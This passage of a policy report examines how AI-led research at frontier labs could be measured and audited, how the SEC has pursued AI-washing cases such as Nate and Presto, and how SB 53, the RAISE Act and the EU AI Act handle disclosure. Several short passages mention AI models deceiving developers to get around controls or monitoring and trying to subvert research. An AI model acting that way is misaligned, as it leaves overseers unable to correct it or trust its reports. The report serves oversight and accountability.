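The auditor could check task ratings by having outsiders rate a random sample again without seeing the company's answers. Suppose a company reports that AI leads 26% of its research tasks, and it rated 104 of the 400 tasks in the sample as "leads". The outsiders lower 40 of those to "collaborates" and raise 12 others to "leads". By their count, AI leads 76 tasks, or 19%. That is seven percentage points below the company's figure, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points on the difference. The difference is too large to be chance, so the company would have to correct its figure or show that the outsiders had misunderstood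 the work.

The company would also have to tell the auditor before changing its method, so that the auditor could calculate one month's figure with both the old and new methods. If a new way of counting sub-agents gave 40% more agent-hours for the same month, readers would know that the increase came from the change in method, not from more automation.

An audit report should also state how much confidence the figures deserve. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, where the auditor has found no sign of a serious error, from reasonable assurance, where the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the figures are free of serious errors. An auditor could give reasonable assurance on agent-hours that match the logs, token counts and bills, but not on an estimate of AI's effect on progress. For such an estimate, the auditor could still confirm the inputs and judge whether the method was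 sensible.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Cost is the weakest objection to such audits. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time, or about $160,000 assuming a cost of $300,000 per person per year. OpenAI's published figures imply that its researchers each use an average of at least $940 of inference a day, so 170 of them would spend about as much in one day. Rating 400 tasks again at half an hour each would take one person five weeks. The company's own staff would also have to find data, answer questions and check drafts for secrets, which could easily cost more than the auditors do.

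Staff privacy is a more serious concern. Session logs contain what employees typed, including their mistakes and remarks about colleagues, and a manager could use them to judge performance. Chan and colleagues observe that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. An audit should therefore focus on the agents' side of the record. Much of the counting doesn't require anyone to read the logs. Anthropic has published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and a company could study its own staff's sessions in a similar way. Checking ratings still requires people to read some sessions, and in a small team, colleagues could easily guess whose they were. Auditors could read those sessions on the company's premises, with names removed, under a rule that managers never learn which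 sessions were read.

Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he defended them, arguing that competitors could use the information to speed up their own research. If he is right, publishing everything could speed up the process the audit is meant to track.

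For most figures, auditors can avoid this problem by publishing the result of a check without the data behind it. A competitor would learn nothing about how to train a model from the fact that agent-hours matched token records to within 8%, or that outsiders put AI's share of tasks at 19% instead of 26%. Estimates of progress are harder to publish safely because their credibility depends on the detailed evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with third-party auditors or key government decision-makers. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting METR's report, supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the evidence, though they would have to keep it confidential to protect it from competitors.

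## Securities cases over exaggerated AI claims

An auditor can check a company's figures only if the company cooperates, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can demand internal records and sue a company that misleads investors. Since 2024 it has used these powers against AI-washing, which means misleading investors or customers about how much a company uses AI or what its AI does. *The First Real Test*, a review of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, points out that the SEC is applying old law to a new industry. The SEC had brought a similar case in 2018, when it accused the blood-testing company Theranos of promoting its own analyser to investors while running most samples on modified commercial machines.

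### Applying the rule to "AI writes 80% of our code"

The best-known rule, Rule 10b-5, applies when someone buys or sells securities such as shares. The SEC must prove that a statement was false, or misleading because it left something out. It must also prove that the fact was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and that the speaker acted knowingly or recklessly. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act covers people who offer or sell securities, and parts of it require only negligence. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

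Suppose a company tells investors that "AI writes 80% of our code". Whether this is false depends on the counting rule. In the hypothetical repository with four percentages, defensible rules gave shares from 30% to 90%. If the company gave no definition, the SEC would have to show that investors would have understood the claim in a way that made it false. If the company specified lines merged in May, anyone with access to the repository could check the figure. A precise definition therefore helps readers but increases the company's legal risk.

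Saying nothing is safer still, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, although half-truths do. A company that describes its research as "less than twice as fast" when its best estimate is 1.97 times may be telling a half-truth, but the rule doesn't require it to mention the speed-up at all.

If a company says that AI's share of the work is 80%, an error of a few percentage points would probably not be material. If the true share were 40%, the error could well be material, especially if the company sells coding agents and presents its own use of them as proof that they work. An executive who said 80% after reading an internal report of 40% would have a hard time denying intent, while one who trusted a faulty labelling system might have been negligent, or not at fault at all.

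Courts usually dismiss claims over vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery. "AI is transforming how we build software" is too vague to prove false, but someone can check a figure like 80%. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics. A cautious company could follow this sensible legal advice by replacing its numbers with vague descriptions, which would leave outsiders knowing less.

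Forecasts get more protection than statements about the present. A wrong prediction that AI will write 90% of code within six months isn't fraudulent if the speaker believed it and had a reasonable basis for it. Federal law also shields public companies from private suits over a forecast if it carried meaningful warnings or if the plaintiffs can't prove the speaker knew it was false. This shield doesn't cover initial public offerings, suits by the SEC, or statements about the present such as "AI writes 80% of our code".

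### Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto

The first AI-washing cases had little to do with measurement. In March 2024, the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had advertised AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". According to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024), the SEC alleged that neither had developed the AI it promised. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in the combined $400,000 about every six minutes, so fines of this size would hardly deter a frontier developer.

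The case against Presto Automation, a listed restaurant-technology company, is more relevant because it concerned how a rate was defined. Presto sold Presto Voice, which used speech recognition to take drive-through orders. It told investors that the product eliminated human order-taking and reported that 95% of orders were completed without intervention, according to Cooley PubCo (2025). But people had to enter every order on the original version of Presto's own technology. On a later version, they entered about 70% of orders between June and December 2023.

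According to the SEC's order, Presto arrived at its high rate by counting only interventions by restaurant staff, leaving out the workers in the Philippines and India who processed the vast majority of orders. Suppose restaurant staff step in on 5 of every 100 orders and off-site workers enter 70. Presto's method would count 95% of orders as needing no intervention, although at most 30% would qualify under the ordinary meaning of the words.

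A company therefore can't always defend a figure by citing a private definition that makes it true. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it advertised research "without human involvement" but counted only its own researchers, leaving out contractors who corrected the agents' work. Ropes & Gray (2025) reports, however, that the SEC ordered Presto to stop but imposed no civil penalty, citing the company's financial condition and cooperation.

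### Nate

The most detailed case concerns Nate, a private start-up whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retail website. In April 2025, the SEC sued its founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors charged him criminally. No court has yet tested the allegations described below.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked Saniger in early 2020 about Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% for the most important customers and websites. At the time, contract workers were completing virtually all orders by hand. Within about five weeks, that investor and another had each invested $4 million.

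Nate raised roughly $34 million more in 2021, including $5.4 million from the investor who had asked the question. On 11 June, an employee who worked on automation confirmed to Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that month. Nate did not begin to automate a significant portion of orders until the autumn, when it used simple bots trained to work on specific websites.

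The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during product demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded, and gave them a list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, adds that Nate had an internal dashboard showing its automation rate. Saniger restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret, sometimes claiming it was a trade secret.

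Nate failed to raise more money after The Information questioned its use of AI in June 2022, and it closed the following January. Investors lost tens of millions of dollars. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud, each carrying a maximum of 20 years in prison. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first of its kind to head towards trial instead of a settlement. A verdict would be the first real test of the SEC's approach, since companies that settled never had to argue about how far a claim about AI can legally go.

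### Why Nate is easier to prove than a code share

Saniger gave the number to an investor who had asked when people needed to get involved. He hedged by referring to "the automation piece only" and assuming a representative set of users, but someone asking that question would still have concluded that most orders didn't need people. Internal records contradicted the number, and the regular updates from Nate's engineers are evidence that Saniger knew it was wrong. The SEC doesn't have to prove that investors relied on the claim, but the $4 million that followed is good evidence that it was material.

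| | Nate | "AI writes 80% of our code" |
|---|---|---|
| What the rate measures | Orders completed without a person | Lines, characters or changes, possibly undefined |
| Rate claimed | 93% to 97% | 80% |
| Rate in internal records | About zero | Depends on the counting rule |
| Evidence of intent | Updates from engineers, a restricted dashboard | An internal figure that contradicts the public one, if it exists |

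The size of the gap between the reported and recorded figures matters as much as the records themselves. Several reasonable ways of counting could produce a reported 80% from a recorded 50%, but none could produce 93% from zero. A frontier developer also has honest reasons, such as competition, to restrict access to its figures, so a secret dashboard would be weaker evidence of fraud there than at Nate.

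Estimates of uplift would be even harder to challenge. Suppose a company said, based on a staff survey, that AI made its researchers four times as fast. If the company had invented or altered the answers, the SEC could prove that, but it would struggle to prove that the researchers were really only twice as fast. The SEC's strongest case would be against a company that had also run a randomized trial, found a much smaller effect and not disclosed it.

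### Later cases and private suits

The SEC continued to pursue AI-washing cases after the administration changed in 2025, and the law firm Weil cites the Nate case as one sign of this. But some cases that look like AI-washing are mainly about ordinary financial fraud. Paul Roberts, the former chief executive of the advertising firm Kubient, claimed that its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, when according to the SEC it had analysed no actual data. Roberts pleaded guilty and received a year and a day in prison in March 2025, but in connection with an accounting fraud scheme, so his sentence does not show what the penalty would be for exaggerating an AI's abilities alone. In April 2026, prosecutors in New York charged officers of a company that claimed to offer AI-driven business automation, but the statements at issue were about its finances.

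Investors can also sue without waiting for the SEC. They filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to figures Quinn Emanuel cites from Cornerstone Research. These figures don't include the outcomes of the suits. Private suits can involve far more money than the SEC's early AI settlements. For example, if a false claim raised the price of an $83 share by 1%, people who bought 100 million shares would have overpaid by about $80 million.

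The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and can act when a company deceives its customers. It could challenge a false claim about AI-written code in an advertisement for a coding agent, even if the company had never sold shares. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the FTC sent Anthropic a demand in October 2026 for information on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. The demand doesn't establish wrongdoing, and the topics Franzen lists don't specifically include claims about AI-led research.

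### Companies that understate

Every company in the main cases made its AI look better than it was, but a frontier developer facing a limit on automated research would want to understate AI's role. Rule 10b-5 covers both kinds of false statement, but an investor may not care that AI led 70% of the research instead of the 40% the company reported, as long as the models sell.

A legal limit could change that by making the figure financially important. For uncertain events, courts weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter. Suppose a regulator can delay the next model of any company where AI leads more than half of the research. If the company that reported 40% has a 10% chance of getting caught, and a delay would cost it $4 billion, the expected loss is $400 million. Investors could reasonably want to know about that risk. But investors also profit from the understatement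 until the regulator finds out, so few have a reason to complain.

Private companies are harder to police than listed ones. The rules covered Nate because it sold shares, but it made its claims in meetings, emails and pitch documents that the public never saw. The SEC sued more than five years after Saniger's email about the 93% to 97% success rate. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in just six months, so a court may penalize a company for a false figure long after the true one would have been useful to a regulator.

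### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft of its share prospectus to the SEC on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later, it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. The timing gave Anthropic a reason to want an impressive number, though it also urged an industry-wide pause in AI development in the same post (Fortune, 2026). Based on what is publicly known, a fraud case over the 80% figure would be weak, because Anthropic defined the figure and acknowledged gaps in its attribution system.

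The company filed its public prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. The ban on misleading investors already applied to its private share sales, but the listing increased its legal risk. People who buy shares in a public offering can generally sue over a material error in the prospectus without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Gunderson Dettmer's *‘AI-Washing’* warns listed companies to expect scrutiny of their press releases, social media posts and earnings calls as well. An executive's offhand "pretty much 100%" is therefore riskier now than it was in January.

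AI-led research is central to what Anthropic tells investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that reading is right, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that an overstated or understated figure for how much research Claude leads is immaterial. However, most statements about closing the loop are forecasts, which Anthropic can make without saying how much research Claude leads now. Franzen's account of the filing mentions no figure for AI-written code, but reports a warning that human reviewers may not keep pace with autonomous systems.

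Anthropic has also promoted Claude's work on chip design, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. Toner and colleagues count chip design work as AI research.

Such a claim can appear in a prospectus without anyone having verified it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

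## Whether transparency laws could require these figures

Securities law can punish a company for giving investors a false figure, but it doesn't require any company to report how much of its research AI does. The new transparency laws for frontier developers could require this. Toner and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the first of these laws did not focus on signs of automated AI research. None of the three laws below requires companies to report a specific figure, but they differ in how easily someone could add such a requirement.

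| Law | Covers models trained with more than | Who could add a figure | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The legislature | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Probably the regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
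| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Mainly legislators, or the drafters of its code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

### California's SB 53

Most of the duties in *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A laboratory that sold almost nothing and used its models only for its own research would not have these duties, no matter how much of that research AI systems did.

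Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from using its own models internally. The company sets its own thresholds. If it wrote that AI may lead no more than half of its research, it would have to keep to that limit, because the state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework. But the company could drop the limit if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

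Companies must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. These reports are a poor place for a research metric because the law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. If a company used a model only for internal research for six months, it would not have to publish a report on that model during that time.

The closest existing requirement is that large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human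 oversight, or evading control. Faster research alone doesn't meet that definition, so a company would need to mention AI's share of its research only if the share affected its assessment of a risk such as loss of control.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these internal assessments public. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

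SB 53 already covers part of one metric that Chan and colleagues proposed, the number of times AI systems try to subvert research. The law gives a company 15 days to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. From 2027, the state will send the legislature and the governor anonymised totals from these reports every year. Lawmakers could copy this arrangement for figures on how much research AI does.

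The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. Unlike Rule 10b-5, the ban applies even if nobody bought shares. It probably wouldn't apply to an advertisement that exaggerates AI's share of the code, because that isn't about catastrophic risk, but it probably would apply to a risk report that cites a modest speed-up as a reason for reassurance. Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" looks like a claim of this second kind. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic's central estimate was below two.

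Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could still obtain a redacted figure.

California's regulators have no general power to demand new figures, so requiring them would take a new law. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules about accepting federal incident reports in place of the state's own, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered.

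### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies much of SB 53, including the revenue threshold, the confidential summaries, the ban on false statements and the redaction rules. It is stricter about timing. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and they need the regulator's approval to submit the summaries on any schedule other than every three months.

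The most important difference is that the amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026) creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. This rulemaking section probably lets the office require a figure for automated research without new legislation. A company could object that "may consider" is weaker than "may impose", or that the Act is about catastrophic risk, not the pace of research. The office could reply that a company whose agents do most of its research with little supervision is more likely to lose control of them, which is a risk the Act covers.

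Registration is a less certain route. Large developers must file a statement containing "all the information required by the office", and renew it every two years or whenever that information changes materially. The Act mostly lists items about ownership and contacts, so a court might not let the office add a research metric. If the court allowed it, a rise like Anthropic's, from under 1% to 26% of research work in six months, would surely count as a material change and require a new filing.

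New York is continuing to implement the RAISE Act. It opened registration on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act a week later.

### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois has gone further than either state in checking compliance. Its July 2026 law is the first to require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). If a company's framework included a measure of automated research, the auditor would presumably check whether the company had applied it.

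The EU relies more on private reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU AI Act, under which companies disclose similar information directly to regulators. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities for companies to consider when they assess a model, but assessing that ability doesn't measure how much research the model has actually done. The European Commission can demand information it needs to check compliance, so it could ask for internal figures in a particular case. Requiring companies to report them regularly would probably mean changing the code or the Act.

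The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

Companies can use the same document in California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under SB 53 and as its public summary under the EU code. If OpenAI added a measure of research automation to that document, Californian and European regulators could both hold the company to it.

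### Pre-emption and the White House accord

Federal action could still remove the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress had not acted by 9 September 2026, when *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026), urged it to pass national safety rules before adjourning.

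The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary route to disclosure. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. These auditors could then check figures on research automation at little extra cost. But a company can stop volunteering a figure when it becomes embarrassing, which is when outsiders most need to see it.

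### Who has asked for reporting

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would require companies to publish reports describing how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Companies would also share measurements privately with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, and assessors certified by CAISI would check those measurements periodically. A company may be able to meet the public requirement by describing how it tracks its progress, without publishing the results. In September, OpenAI called for companies to track their progress publicly, which sounds more like a duty to publish results.

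OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the proposed duties have to come in a certain order and depend on groundwork that OpenAI doesn't spell out. OpenAI says policymakers lack reliable ways to measure this progress. If Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had developed a method, New York would lose its power to require a figure and nothing would replace it.

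Chan and colleagues prefer that companies report to governments confidentially, perhaps with only industry totals made public. They recommend four metrics: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the division of computing power, and the capital share. The list omits AI's share of code and agent-hours, which are among the figures companies most like to publish. Industry totals protect secrets only if enough companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

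Anthropic has published task ratings and compute figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. That is also a good reason to require disclosure by law, since outsiders have no other way to get the evidence if a company stops providing it.

### The case against a mandate

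The most serious objection is that nobody knows which measure to require. OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary and says that figures such as the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret. A law written in 2024 might have adopted the formula Google's engineers used then, which counted accepted suggestions. Companies would still have to report that figure today, though it would miss much of what agents do now, because an agent can write a whole file without anyone accepting a suggestion.

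Lawmakers can reduce this danger by writing the duty to report into the law and letting a regulator revise the definition every year. That gives the regulator a lot of discretion, and companies will lobby over each revision, but replacing a bad definition would not require a new law.

Cost is a weaker objection. These laws apply their main duties to a few rich companies, which already keep many of the records. An outside assessment as large as METR's at Anthropic would cost about $160,000, or 0.03% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. Staff time and the risk of leaks would probably be larger burdens.

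Waiting also has a drawback, because if AI's share of research rises by another 25 percentage points before a law passes, regulators will have no reliable earlier figures to compare with the new ones. A cheap precaution would be to require companies to keep their agent logs, task samples and survey answers now, so that regulators could work out the earlier figures once they had settled on a measure.

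### Public figures, confidential reports and thresholds

The form of the legal duty affects whether a company will want to report a higher or lower figure. Suppose AI leads 40% of a company's research, but the company could report anything from 30% to 55% using defensible counting rules.

If the company must publish the figure and also sells coding agents, it will be tempted to choose the rule that gives 55%. Publication lets many people, including employees and competitors, look for mistakes, but outsiders can't check much without access to records. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares disclosure without auditing to a law that made Walmart report its income but provided no auditors.

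Customers don't see a confidential report, so the company has less reason to exaggerate. It may instead choose 30% if it fears that the regulator will intervene. It can also disclose more details that competitors could use, but only the regulator can notice a contradiction. Regulators could at least compare reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have.

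A threshold gives companies the strongest incentive to understate their figures, but only when they are near it. If new duties begin at 50%, a company has little reason to understate its share while every defensible counting rule gives 20% or 30%. Once the true share reaches 52%, the company has a strong reason to find a rule that gives 49%.

Penalties as small as the present ones would not prevent this. Suppose crossing the threshold would delay a company's next model at a cost of $40 million, and the company files four false quarterly reports to avoid the delay. If each report counts as one violation, the company would pay at most $4 million in California or $10 million in New York, even if the state caught all four. To deter misreporting, the maximum penalty would have to increase with the amount the company gained from it.

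A threshold can also take effect too late. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which requires progress to run at five times the normal pace for several months. Seven months at that pace would bring almost three years of ordinary progress before the threshold triggered any response. The post also criticises OpenAI for certifying its own position relative to the threshold and for not defining the improvement it is measuring.

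The post proposes halting development once METR's tests show that models can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. A company would have less room to misreport this, because METR is an outside organization. But this threshold measures what models can do rather than how a company uses them, and the tests may not be able to measure tasks that long. Earlier in 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what its tests could measure. Two months of full-time work is about 20 times as long.

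Several small steps would work better than one large one. For example, a law could require a company to report yearly from the start, to report quarterly once AI led 20% of its research, and to have an outside audit at 35%, with no limit applying until 50%. The company would still want to stay below 50%, but an auditor would have been checking its figures well before then.

### What a reporting clause would have to define

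A sensible minimum would make the headline figures public and keep the details confidential. In plain words, the clause could read:

1. Every three months, a large frontier developer reports what share of its AI research tasks was at each automation level from 0 to 5.
2. AI research means all work to develop and improve AI systems, including safety research. It includes work by affiliates and contractors, and work done with unreleased models.
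3. The regulator sets the rules for listing, dividing and weighting tasks, and reviews them once a year.
4. Human approval counts as supervision only if the person could reject the result and examined it closely enough to have a realistic chance of finding a serious mistake.
5. The company reports safety research, capabilities research and work that serves both as separate groups.
6. A company that changes its method also recalculates the previous quarter's figures with the new one.
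7. The company keeps the underlying records for five years, and an independent auditor draws samples from them.
8. The company publishes the shares and sends the task descriptions to the regulator in confidence.
9. If the company publishes any other figure for AI's part in its research, it explains why that figure differs.
10. The company must not make a materially false or misleading statement about these figures. Reasonable estimates made in good faith are exempt.

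Several of these items close gaps in current laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count affiliates' revenue, but an affiliate is a person or company under common control, so the term leaves out an independent contractor whose agents help build a model. Both laws refer to conduct without "meaningful human oversight" but do not define the phrase. The ninth item would make it harder for a company to give customers and a regulator very different figures, such as 90% and 0%.

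The clause calls for task ratings because outsiders can re-rate a sample and compare the results. It leaves out how much AI speeds up research, which matters more but depends on disputed estimates.

New York's office could probably adopt most of this clause by rule. Its power to adopt the tenth item is more doubtful, because the RAISE Act's ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and a company's own framework. The attorney general could sue for a penalty if a company failed to file a compliant report, but a ban on misleading claims about research automation in advertisements or interviews would probably need new legislation.
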